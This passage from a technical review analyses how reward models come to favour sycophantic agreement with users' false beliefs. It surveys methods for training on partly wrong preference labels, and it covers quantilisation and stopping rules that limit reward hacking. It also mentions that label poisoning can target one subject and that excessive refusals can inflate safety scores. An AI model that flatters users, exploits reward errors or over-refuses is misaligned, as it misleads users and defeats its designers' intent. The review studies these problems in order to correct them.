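where q is the response's reward quantile and ties are assumed not to occur. In the example with two kinds of response, which does have ties, best-of-16 returns a correction only if all 16 candidates are corrections. Agreement rises from 20% to 97%, or from 1% to 15%, and it would rise just as much if the reward gap were a tenth of the size, because only the ranking counts.

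### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user had added a tentative opinion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggested that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the responses with three open reward models, of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

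Agreeing responses scored higher on average than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and corrective responses scored higher on the rest. The paper calls a higher average score for agreeing responses a positive reward tilt. The share of prompts with this tilt was similar for all three reward models.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to responses from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt, as predicted. This model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

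The best-of-N result is less surprising because the same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the responses. It mainly shows that a tilt measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The estimate of 30–40% is also uncertain. The instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging or assertive style, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment intensity. One of their templates had the user suggest the correct answer, and one sample prompt asked for the model's favourite colour, so some of the rewarded agreement may not have been sycophantic.

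Stronger reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, each only on questions it got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer in 24–63% of cases. The model that led a standard reward-model leaderboard did so in 31%.

### Other sources of sycophancy

None of these experiments traces a reward model's tilt back to its raters. Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap but not B, so they tested the step from reward to behaviour, while the step from labels to reward is supported only by a theorem. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contributed.

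*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the data are neutral. The paper measures sycophancy by whether a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer when the user objects. It attributes the effect to an interaction between the training objective and the choice of "teacher" model used to generate the preference data. Checking the labels in such data for a preference for agreement might not reveal the problem.

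Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human judgements with explicit rules or supervision by other models. That could remove the raters' bias, but the rules can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, the model wrote that the grader should reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

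They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each of 20 such sets of instructions, and on 20 opposite sets. Models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, against 36.9% for the opposite sets. The difference was small but appeared for all 20 values, and it grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

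### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the labels. Their corrected reward for a prompt that signals a false belief is

r̂(x, y) − λ·A(x, y),

where A is 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For other prompts, the reward stays the same. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = β log(w₁/w₀),

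or zero if correction already has the larger average weight. In the example where 60% of raters prefer agreement, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the reward gap and leaves the share of agreeing responses at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting policy, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the result of ordinary training. Developers could also use a single λ for all prompts, which would hold sycophancy at its starting level on average.

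The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what the starting policy already had. It also depends on a reliable detector of agreement. A response can endorse a belief through selective framing without saying that the user is right, and a detector that misses this would let the policy earn the full reward for subtle agreement. The detector is another learned signal, and its errors matter more the harder developers optimise against it.

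Developers must also know which beliefs are false. They can know this for training prompts built around known misconceptions, but not for most of what users write. Penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming things that are true. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in a reward model's internal activations that represented agreement with the user, they couldn't reduce false agreement without also reducing warranted agreement or causing other problems.

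Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction end to end, but they cite an earlier experiment as evidence that penalties of this kind work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy inside a reward model, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a language model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used best-of-N to choose among its comments. As N increased, the comments chosen using the reward model UltraRM alone followed the user's opinion more closely, while those chosen with the penalty followed it less closely.

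This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment measured flattery about poems, not agreement with false beliefs, and did not test whether the penalty made the comments worse in other ways. It also stopped at N = 32, a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, so it provides little evidence about whether a policy under much stronger optimisation pressure would learn to be sycophantic in ways the probe misses. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

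More recently, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related penalty during training. The preference data made models sycophantic although no single example was responsible, and changing only the data or the loss did not prevent this. Penalising the model for relying on its internal representation of sycophancy when it ranked responses reduced the behaviour in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. A simple probe could still detect sycophancy inside the trained models, but only after the researchers refitted it, so a developer who kept using the old probe could be misled.

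### Can a faithful reward model be corrupt?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the raters' preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. This is right in their idealised setting, where the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. But the reward model is still corrupt if the designers wanted the language model to correct false beliefs, because the designers' standard defines the true reward. The error was already in the labels, and a method that corrects for random label flips can even make it worse.

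Whether the labels are mistaken depends on why raters choose responses that agree with the user. Some may share the user's misconception and would probably change their labels if they knew the facts. Others may know that the user is wrong but prefer the kinder response. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, and that using separate raters would reduce sycophancy.

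They did not test this, and separate raters would probably not solve the problem completely. Sharma and colleagues showed people other users' misconceptions and asked them to compare responses that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong with persuasive responses that endorsed it. These raters, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

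A mistaken rater and a kind one can produce identical labels. Developers can check the facts if the question is about muscle and fat, but a disputed moral claim may have no fact to check. In that case, developers have to decide what they want the model to do before they can call a label wrong.

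## Methods that correct or filter wrong labels

Noise-tolerant methods are designed to train on partly wrong labels and still produce the result that correct labels would have given. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any such method needs an assumption about the errors or information from outside the labels. Some methods assume that labels flip at random at a known rate. Others assume that wrong labels are rare, or that they contradict the labels on similar responses. A few also use a small set of trusted labels. Researchers usually test these methods by flipping labels on purpose, so the results depend heavily on which labels they flip.

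### Correcting the loss for random flips

Suppose each label is reversed at random with probability ε, and the developers know ε. Let L be the ordinary training loss for a pair with the correct label, and L′ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed.

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, hedges between the two possible labels. For a pair whose recorded label is correct, its loss is

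(1 − ε)L + εL′.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result. The loss of their method, robust DPO or rDPO, is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

If the recorded label is wrong, L and L′ trade places in both formulas. This happens with probability ε, so the average rDPO loss is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL]} / (1 − 2ε)

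= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L / (1 − 2ε)

= L.

The terms in L′ cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so on average the rDPO loss on flipped labels equals the ordinary loss on correct ones.

Because of the difference in sign, rDPO undoes the effect of the flips, while cDPO applies it a second time. In the earlier example with ε = 0.2, flips reduced the recorded preference rate from 90% to 74%, and the learned reward gap from 2.20 to 1.05. With enough labels, rDPO recovers the gap of 2.20. But cDPO fits a preference rate of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or 64%, which gives a gap of only 0.59. cDPO is instead useful for limiting confidence, because it stops pushing two answers apart once the gap reaches log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however often training repeats the same label.

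Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the rDPO policy can fall short of the best policy. To reach a given quality, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs when every label is correct, the same factor as in the simple comparison of two responses. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes that the starting policy produces sufficiently varied responses.

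Their main experiment closely matched the theory. A small language model, GPT-2 Large, had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers left out pairs with nearly equal rewards, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the policy trained with rDPO had an average true reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with correct labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO reached 0.83.

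The same correction also works when training a separate reward model. With 40% of the labels flipped, a policy trained by reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model scored 0.78. The conservative loss raised this to 0.87 and the robust loss to 0.94, compared with 0.99 with correct labels.

The researchers also trained on HH-RLHF without adding any flips. They did not know its flip rate, so they tried four values and kept the best, 0.1. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, DPO improved the win rate over the starting policy by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

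### When the flip rate is unknown or varies

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, object that rDPO's guarantee holds only if developers set ε to exactly the true flip rate, which they rarely know. This is correct, but the damage depends on the direction of the mistake. If the recorded labels favour an answer at rate q and the developers assume a flip rate of ε′, rDPO fits a preference rate of

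(q − ε′) / (1 − 2ε′).

In the earlier example, q is 0.74 and the true flip rate is 0.2. If the developers assume a flip rate of 0.1, rDPO fits a preference rate of 0.80, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. This is below the correct 2.20 but closer to it than ordinary training gets. If the true flip rate is instead 0.1, so that q is 0.82, and the developers assume 0.2, the formula gives 1.03, which is not a possible preference rate. The loss then has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the two answers apart for as long as it runs.

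Something similar can happen even with the right ε. Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so no other label on the same pair can cancel a flipped one. For a single label, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the gap grows. Labels on similar pairs have to cancel the flip instead, and a model flexible enough to memorise each pair may not benefit from them.

Liang and colleagues compared the methods on two language models and three datasets, with 0, 20 or 40% of the labels flipped at random. They tuned ε separately for each dataset and flip rate, and GPT-4 judged the trained policies' responses. With 40% flips, rDPO beat ordinary DPO in all six model-dataset combinations, by between 0.5 and 10.8 percentage points. With no added flips it lost in all six, as one might expect if it was correcting for flips that were not there. At 20% the results were mixed. The gains are much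 less impressive than a full recovery from 0.88 to 0.99.

The cDPO results in this comparison may be unreliable, because the formula printed in the paper has its two weights swapped, which would train the policy mainly on the reversed labels. If the code had the same error, that would help explain why cDPO scored only 76.3% on one dataset without added label flips, compared with 90.6% for DPO.

A single flip rate is also unrealistic, since raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate ε(x) for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, trains the policy with the loss

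−log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)],

where p is the policy's current probability that the recorded label matches the raters' real preference. The expression inside the brackets is the probability of the recorded label, flips included. The average of this loss does not equal the clean loss, unlike rDPO's, but with enough labels and the right flip rates its minimum is in the same place.

FA-DPO estimates ε(x) with a logistic regression on six features of each pair: the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, their log-probabilities under the policy, and the rewards the policy implies for them. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. If the estimated flip rate for a pair is above one half, the method in effect reverses the label.

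Xu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the right answer if the flip model is accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's preferences are accurate. Neither theorem covers the start of training, when both the flip model and the policy's preferences may be wrong. As with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.8, different combinations of preferences and mistakes can produce the same labels, so telling them apart depends on the features.

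FA-DPO's features prevent it from modelling some important errors. All six stay the same if the two answers swap places, because the differences are absolute values. It can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when two answers differ greatly in length, but not that they favour the longer one, since that would require a high flip rate where the longer answer is worse and a low one where it is better.

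Xu and colleagues made the flips in their experiments depend on the same kinds of features. They used a randomly initialised logistic model, adjusted it to produce the desired share of flips, and reversed the label of every pair that it scored above 0.8. FA-DPO could use only the length features to detect the pattern. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with FA-DPO reached 78.9% accuracy on clean test pairs, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 64.0% for rDPO. Its responses beat those of the starting model 68.5% of the time, compared with about 56% for the other two methods.

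This shows that correcting for content-dependent flips can work when the pattern is learnable. But a fixed rule based on a few features is much easier to learn than most human errors. In a smaller model, FA-DPO's accuracy was higher with 40% of labels flipped (70.8%) than with 10% (67.2%), which suggests that the artificial pattern became easier to detect as it covered more of the data.

The same tests show why accuracy is not enough to judge a method. As the share of flipped labels in UltraFeedback rose from 0 to 40%, the smaller model's accuracy under ordinary DPO fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to chance, but its win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%.

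### Treating wrong labels as rare outliers

Another approach needs no flip rate but assumes that most labels are fine and a few are badly wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own offset, δ. Their method, R³M, models the probability of the recorded label as

σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) + δ).

A large positive offset δ explains a strange label without changing the reward. Without a penalty, offsets could explain every label and the reward model would learn nothing, so training adds an ℓ1 penalty, λ|δ|, for each offset. This penalty tends to set most offsets to exactly zero.

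For given scores, the best offset has a simple formula:

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0},

where the gap is r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected). With λ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero. If the reward model scores the recorded favourite 4 points too low to agree with the label, the offset is 4 and cancels the difference. If it scores the favourite higher, the offset is zero. Computing the offsets adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

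The offsets cap each label's influence. In ordinary training, a label pulls on the scores with strength 1 − σ(gap), which approaches 1 as the reward model and the label disagree more strongly. Under R³M, the pull never exceeds λ.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned reward is at most proportional to

(s + number of possible state–action pairs) / n,

where s is the number of corrupted comparisons and n the number of comparisons. For a language model, a state–action pair is a prompt with one response. The offsets can have any value up to a fixed limit, so the theorem covers deliberate sabotage as well as accidents. But for the error to disappear as the dataset grows, s must grow more slowly than n. A steady 5% of wrong labels leaves an error that more data does not remove.

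The theorem also does not show that R³M improves on ordinary training. It assumes a penalty weight λ so high that each unit of offset adds more penalty than it can remove from the rest of the loss, so the best value of every offset is zero. R³M then becomes ordinary reward learning, and the bound applies to both. The evidence for the method has to come from experiments, in which the researchers tuned λ to lower values.

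A limit on the total number of false labels also does little to protect any one subject. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern a particular political party. An attacker who controls 1% of the labels can reverse every label about the party. The theorem bounds the error averaged over all comparisons, so the bound can be small even if the reward model has learned the opposite of what honest raters wanted on that subject.

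Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated robots, using the simulator's own reward to generate labels and then to judge the trained policies. They tried three kinds of error:

- random mistakes, more common when two clips of behaviour were nearly equally good;
- short-sighted labels, from a simulated rater who gave most weight to the end of each clip;
- reversed labels on the clearest pairs, where the true rewards differed most.

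R³M had the higher average in 26 of the 27 settings, though the results often overlapped across random seeds. When the labels had the most random mistakes, R³M raised a hopping robot's return from 36% to 65% of the return from training on the true reward. Gains were mostly smaller with short-sighted labels. With the most short-sighted rater, a running robot's return rose from 69% to 79%. This is encouraging because short-sightedness is a systematic error, although R³M removed only part of the damage.

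Ordinary training and R³M both failed when the researchers reversed the clearest 25% of labels. The running robot got 9% of the possible return with ordinary training and 21% with R³M. Wu found that reversing the clearest 30% of pairs in HH-RLHF left most of the signal intact, so the effect of such errors must depend on the task or on how researchers measure it.

For language, the team combined R³M with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF and on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Without added label flips, the policy's win rate over the starting model, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, rose from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarisation. R³M also did better than DPO when the team flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random.

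R³M gave positive offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. These percentages are not estimates of the error rate, because λ controls how many offsets are positive. Bukharin and colleagues take the positive offsets as a sign that both datasets contain wrong labels. Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that received them than with the other labels, which suggests that many of those labels are at least doubtful.

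### Letting a bad enough label lose all influence

R³M limits the influence of a wrong label but never removes it. A stronger property, which statisticians call "redescending", is that a label's influence first rises and then falls back to zero as the label disagrees more with the model. The 2025 method Hölder-DPO uses a loss designed to have this property. The idea is that a label that strongly contradicts everything else the model has learned is more likely to be wrong than right.

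ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the DPO loss, equal to σ(−gap), where the gap is the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Unlike the DPO loss, this term never exceeds 1, so when the model scores the rejected response much higher, small changes in the scores barely affect the term. In the main experiments, the new term has 14 times the weight of the DPO loss.

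The table shows how strongly each method pushes the recorded favourite above the other answer, depending on which one the model currently scores higher. A negative number means training pulls the scores together. The numbers can only be compared within a row, because developers can rescale any loss. The table uses ε = 0.2 for the methods that use a flip rate and λ = 0.5 for R³M.

| Method | Favourite 4 points ahead | Scores equal | Favourite 4 points behind |
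|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| cDPO | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| rDPO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| R³M | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ROPO | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| FA-DPO | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

DPO and rDPO give the most gradient weight to the labels the model most disagrees with. This is deliberate in rDPO, because correct labels are supposed to more than offset the wrong ones on average. ROPO's weight falls as the disagreement grows but levels off at about 0.25, because its loss still includes some of the ordinary DPO loss. FA-DPO's weight falls to zero as the disagreement grows, as long as the estimated flip rate is between zero and one half.

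Ignoring labels that the model strongly contradicts is safe only if the model is usually right. Early in training, the model may be confidently wrong, and the labels that could correct it then have the least influence.

ROPO's extra term has another drawback. Liang and colleagues prove that its best solution is the same with or without random flips, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. But that solution assigns a probability of 1 to whichever answer most raters prefer, so a 51–49 split and a unanimous vote lead to the same result. The term tolerates flips because it ignores the size of the majority, which flips distort. This is one reason the researchers keep some of the DPO loss, whose softer preferences they think could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

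### Dropping or reversing suspect labels

Developers can also try to remove wrong labels from the data. ROPO alternates between training the policy and dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest loss. To keep using the prompt from a dropped pair, it draws three new responses from the policy, pairs each one with each of the two original answers, and always labels the new response as worse. It then keeps the pair with the smallest loss. These labels can also be wrong, especially where the policy has become better than the answers in the dataset.

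With 40% of the labels flipped at random, ROPO's win rate with the Mistral model on UltraFeedback was 87.7%, compared with 82.7% for DPO. The lead was much larger on Reddit summaries, at 75.8% to 49.6%. ROPO led on the summaries even when the researchers added no flips, by 79.0% to 63.0%, and they conclude that the original dataset contains many wrong labels. The newly generated pairs may also have helped for reasons unrelated to label errors.

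Liang and colleagues' breakdown of ROPO's results on UltraFeedback does not support their claim that filtering is the most effective part. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Filtering added 1.7 points, and the new responses then lowered it by 0.4 points. With no added flips, the new responses helped most.

Perplexity-aware correction, which Kong and colleagues proposed in 2024, reverses suspect labels instead of dropping them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The method first tunes a model on a small set of trusted comparisons, so that preferred answers should have lower perplexity than rejected ones. If the answer labelled as preferred has much higher perplexity than the other, the method treats the label as wrong and reverses it. This keeps the pair in the dataset, but a mistaken reversal does more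 harm than mistaken filtering, because it adds a wrong label instead of only removing a correct one.

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, looks for labels that contradict those on similar responses. It uses ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. A fixed language model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The method tries to match every human rating to one of the reward model's predicted scores. A match is better if the two responses are similar and the rating is close to the prediction.

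Optimal transport is the mathematical problem of finding the set of matches with the smallest total discrepancy. Its usual form matches every rating, so even an absurd one affects training. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share of the ratings and leaves out those with the largest discrepancies. The reward model then adjusts its scores to reduce the discrepancies in the remaining matches, and the process repeats.

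Suppose ten responses say nearly the same thing, and raters mark nine as good and one as bad. The reward model will probably score all ten as good, so a method that removes ratings the model fits poorly will discard the one bad rating. If the nine good ratings are wrong and the bad one is right, the same method discards the only correct rating.

Pan and colleagues prove that the reward model's error on the kept responses is at most the matching cost plus a term for the wrong ratings that remain among them. Discarding wrong ratings reduces the second term. But the bound doesn't cover the responses whose ratings the method discards, so it would still hold if the reward model were wrong about all of them.

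### Correct labels that look wrong

Filters use a high loss, an unusual perplexity or a lack of agreement with neighbours as indirect signs that a label is wrong, but correct labels can have these features too. Among the 20% of summary pairs with the largest ROPO loss, about 60% had labels that the researchers had flipped, and the rest had their original labels. Among the 20% with the largest ordinary DPO loss, only 34% had flipped labels.

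Some of the correct labels that a filter drops come from raters with minority views. If raters honestly split 75 to 25 on a type of question, a model trained on their labels learns to predict the majority's choice, so the minority's labels have the largest losses. If a filter then removes 20 of every 100 labels, all from the minority, only 5 of the remaining 80 are minority labels, and the reward gap that fits the data rises from 1.10 to 2.71. The policy is then optimised as if raters were nearly unanimous, despite their real difference of opinion. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that most disagreement between raters concerns matters such as length and complexity, which suggests that this situation is common.

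Filtering can also remove correct labels on hard cases. Suppose one answer to a programming question is fluent but contains a subtle bug, while the other is clumsy but correct. A careful rater chooses the correct one. A reward model that has learned to favor fluency scores the buggy answer higher, so the rater's label has a high loss and a filter may drop it. The model is then no longer trained on an example that could have taught it to penalize bugs.

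Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination. If a filter discards it because its label is wrong, the dataset has one fewer prompt on that subject. They recommend dropping 20% of the pairs, but acknowledge that dropping a fixed share can remove too many or too few when the real error rate is unknown.

Experiments confirm that filtering can do harm. Bukharin and colleagues tested a filter that trains a DPO model, drops pairs with a small or negative reward gap, and trains again on the rest. It raised the win rate in summarisation from 57.7% to 62.6%, slightly above R³M's, but reduced it in dialogue from 59.9% to 55.1%. Dialogue preferences are probably more varied and harder to judge, so more of the dropped pairs may have contained useful information.

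### Using a few trusted labels

Developers can avoid some of these problems by paying experts to check a small part of the data. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the experts' labels to estimate how often the other labels are wrong. Like SelectiveRM, it works with ratings of single responses, which here are either good (1) or bad (0). It gives each response x two error rates: μ(x), the probability that raters mark it as bad if it is good, and ν(x), the probability that they mark it as good if it is bad.

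A small neural network guesses both rates from the text. CleanRM uses them to convert each recorded label into an estimate of the true one:

(recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. On average, these corrected values equal the true label. A good response is recorded as 1 in 80% of cases, so its average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1. A bad response is recorded as 1 in 10% of cases, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0.

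CleanRM then uses optimal transport to compare the converted labels with the trusted ones on similar responses. If they differ, it adjusts the network's error rates and repeats the comparison. Once the rates have settled, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss. For a response that raters marked as good, this is

[(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν),

where L₁ is the ordinary loss if the response is good and L₀ the loss if it is bad. For a response marked as bad, the two losses trade places, as do μ and ν. If both error rates equal ε, this is the rDPO correction. Its average equals the loss on correct labels if the estimated rates are right and μ + ν is below 1 for every response.

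CleanRM can correct some errors that a single flip rate can't describe, because it uses separate error rates for wrong and correct answers. Suppose raters mark 70% of confident wrong answers as good but reject only 5% of confident correct ones. The two rates add up to 0.75, which is below 1, so the correction still works in principle even though most labels on the wrong answers are false. The trusted labels have to cover enough confident wrong answers to show this pattern.

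To test the method, Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as trusted and flipped some of the rest. The chance that a response's label was flipped depended on the score the response got from a reward model trained on the original labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the new reward model's predictions explained. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than giving every response the average label.

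| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the best R² of more than 20 methods on all three datasets. Most of its advantage came from the separate error rates. On HelpSteer, using one rate for all responses lowered R² to 0.100, while replacing the corrected loss with one like FA-DPO's, which puts the flips into the predicted probability, lowered R² to 0.232. Several other methods had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM on each dataset, so the ranking depends partly on the measure.

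CleanRM did not need many trusted labels. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, the improvement levelled off once the method used about 60% of the trusted set. Adding trusted labels made almost no difference when 5% of the other labels were wrong, but clearly helped when 15% were wrong.

The researchers also used the reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF to train policies with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety with the ordinary reward model, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM. CleanRM also gave the highest scores on two other safety tests and with a Llama policy. These results are stronger evidence than reward-model accuracy alone, because they show that better labels changed how the trained policies behaved. But all three tests measure safety, and a policy can often improve its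 score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

In these experiments, the trusted labels were original labels that the researchers had not flipped. CleanRM therefore recovered the original dataset's standard, including any bias in it. For UltraFeedback, that standard is GPT-4's judgement.

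## Limiting the damage by optimising less

A reward model can have errors even after its labels have been carefully corrected. Developers can limit how far the policy exploits these errors by optimising less, or by trusting only scores on which several reward models agree. Both methods also give up some true reward where the reward model is right.

### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, means picking at random among the options that score well instead of taking the top one. Everitt and colleagues apply it to their corrupt reward processes. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random and stays there.

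Suppose at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, and the list contains n states. In the worst case, q states on the list are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. The others have a true reward of at least δ, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

δ(1 − q/n).

The researchers also assume that high rewards are common, with at most a share δ of all states having a reward below δ. The list then contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states, which gives

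δ(1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

Raising δ improves the honest states on the list but shortens it, so the corrupt ones make up a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which guarantees a true reward of (1 − √(q/|S|))². No policy can collect more than 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound on the agent's regret is about 0.06. With 1,000 states and one corrupt, the list has at least 32 states, so the agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt one. Under the same conditions, the reward-maximising and corruption-aware agents can have a regret close to 1. The bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

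Randomising helps only because errors tend to occur in the states an optimiser would choose. If corruption were spread randomly across states, the top-scoring state would rarely be corrupt, and choosing it would be better than randomising. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling a list first doesn't help if its order is already random, but it protects against someone who deliberately supplies lists that are slow to sort.

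It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or states. Two common rules, softmax and ε-greedy, randomise over actions. Softmax gives actions with higher estimated values a higher probability, while ε-greedy usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward of almost 1, while 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Both rules choose the corrupt state at least 99% of the time. A quantiliser chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time.

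In the grid experiment where Q-learning never averaged a true reward above 0.04, softmax reached 0.03 with one goal tile and 0.11 with four, while quantilisation reached 0.38 and 0.77 with the best of three thresholds. Results varied greatly between runs because each run could settle on a good tile or the corrupt one. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, the quantiliser averaged only 0.05. Only the goal and corrupt tiles had observed rewards that high, so choosing evenly between them would have averaged 0.45.

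Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one place. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies instead doesn't work, because they may all lead to the same corrupt state, such as the shower. Everitt and colleagues' general version therefore estimates the value of every fixed policy and picks among policies that get their reward from different states. They offer it for theoretical purposes only. A grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies that assign one move to each tile.

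Developers can treat a language model's response as a single action, which makes quantilisation easier. They can draw many responses and pick one at random from the top-scoring 1%. In the earlier example, where one response in a thousand was worthless but scored 10, a tenth of the top 1% would be worthless and the average true reward would be about 2.4, compared with a peak of just under 2.3 for best-of-N. But if developers chose from the top 0.1%, every response in that group would be worthless, so they need some idea of how common overrated responses are to set the cutoff.

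### Penalties and stopping points

The KL penalty and early stopping are common ways to optimise less, although training still pushes the policy towards the highest scores within the limits they set. A KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Observed reward usually keeps rising after true reward peaks, so it can't show developers when to stop optimising. They need some measurements of true reward, or of something closer to it. Meta, for example, chose its cap on reward-model win rates only after a version had done badly with real users.

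*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives a precise condition for soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The paper first replaces each score with its quantile, so the size of an extreme error doesn't matter. As λ rises, the method gets closer to ordinary best-of-N. Developers should stop raising λ when

Cov(true reward, score) = 0

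among the selected responses. Before that point, higher-scoring responses are still better on average. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point from a sample of responses with both scores. The true rewards could come from people or from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use throughout.

In one test, the researchers reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. When N was about 50 or more, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

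HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it seems also to require that average true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. In the earlier example where one response in a thousand got 10 extra points regardless of quality, true reward rose, fell and then recovered. In a case like that, a search could settle on a peak that isn't the highest.

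A good stopping point for one reward model may be wrong for another. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with 25% label noise in which best-of-N made responses worse once N exceeded 16. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates at a time in models that control robots. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

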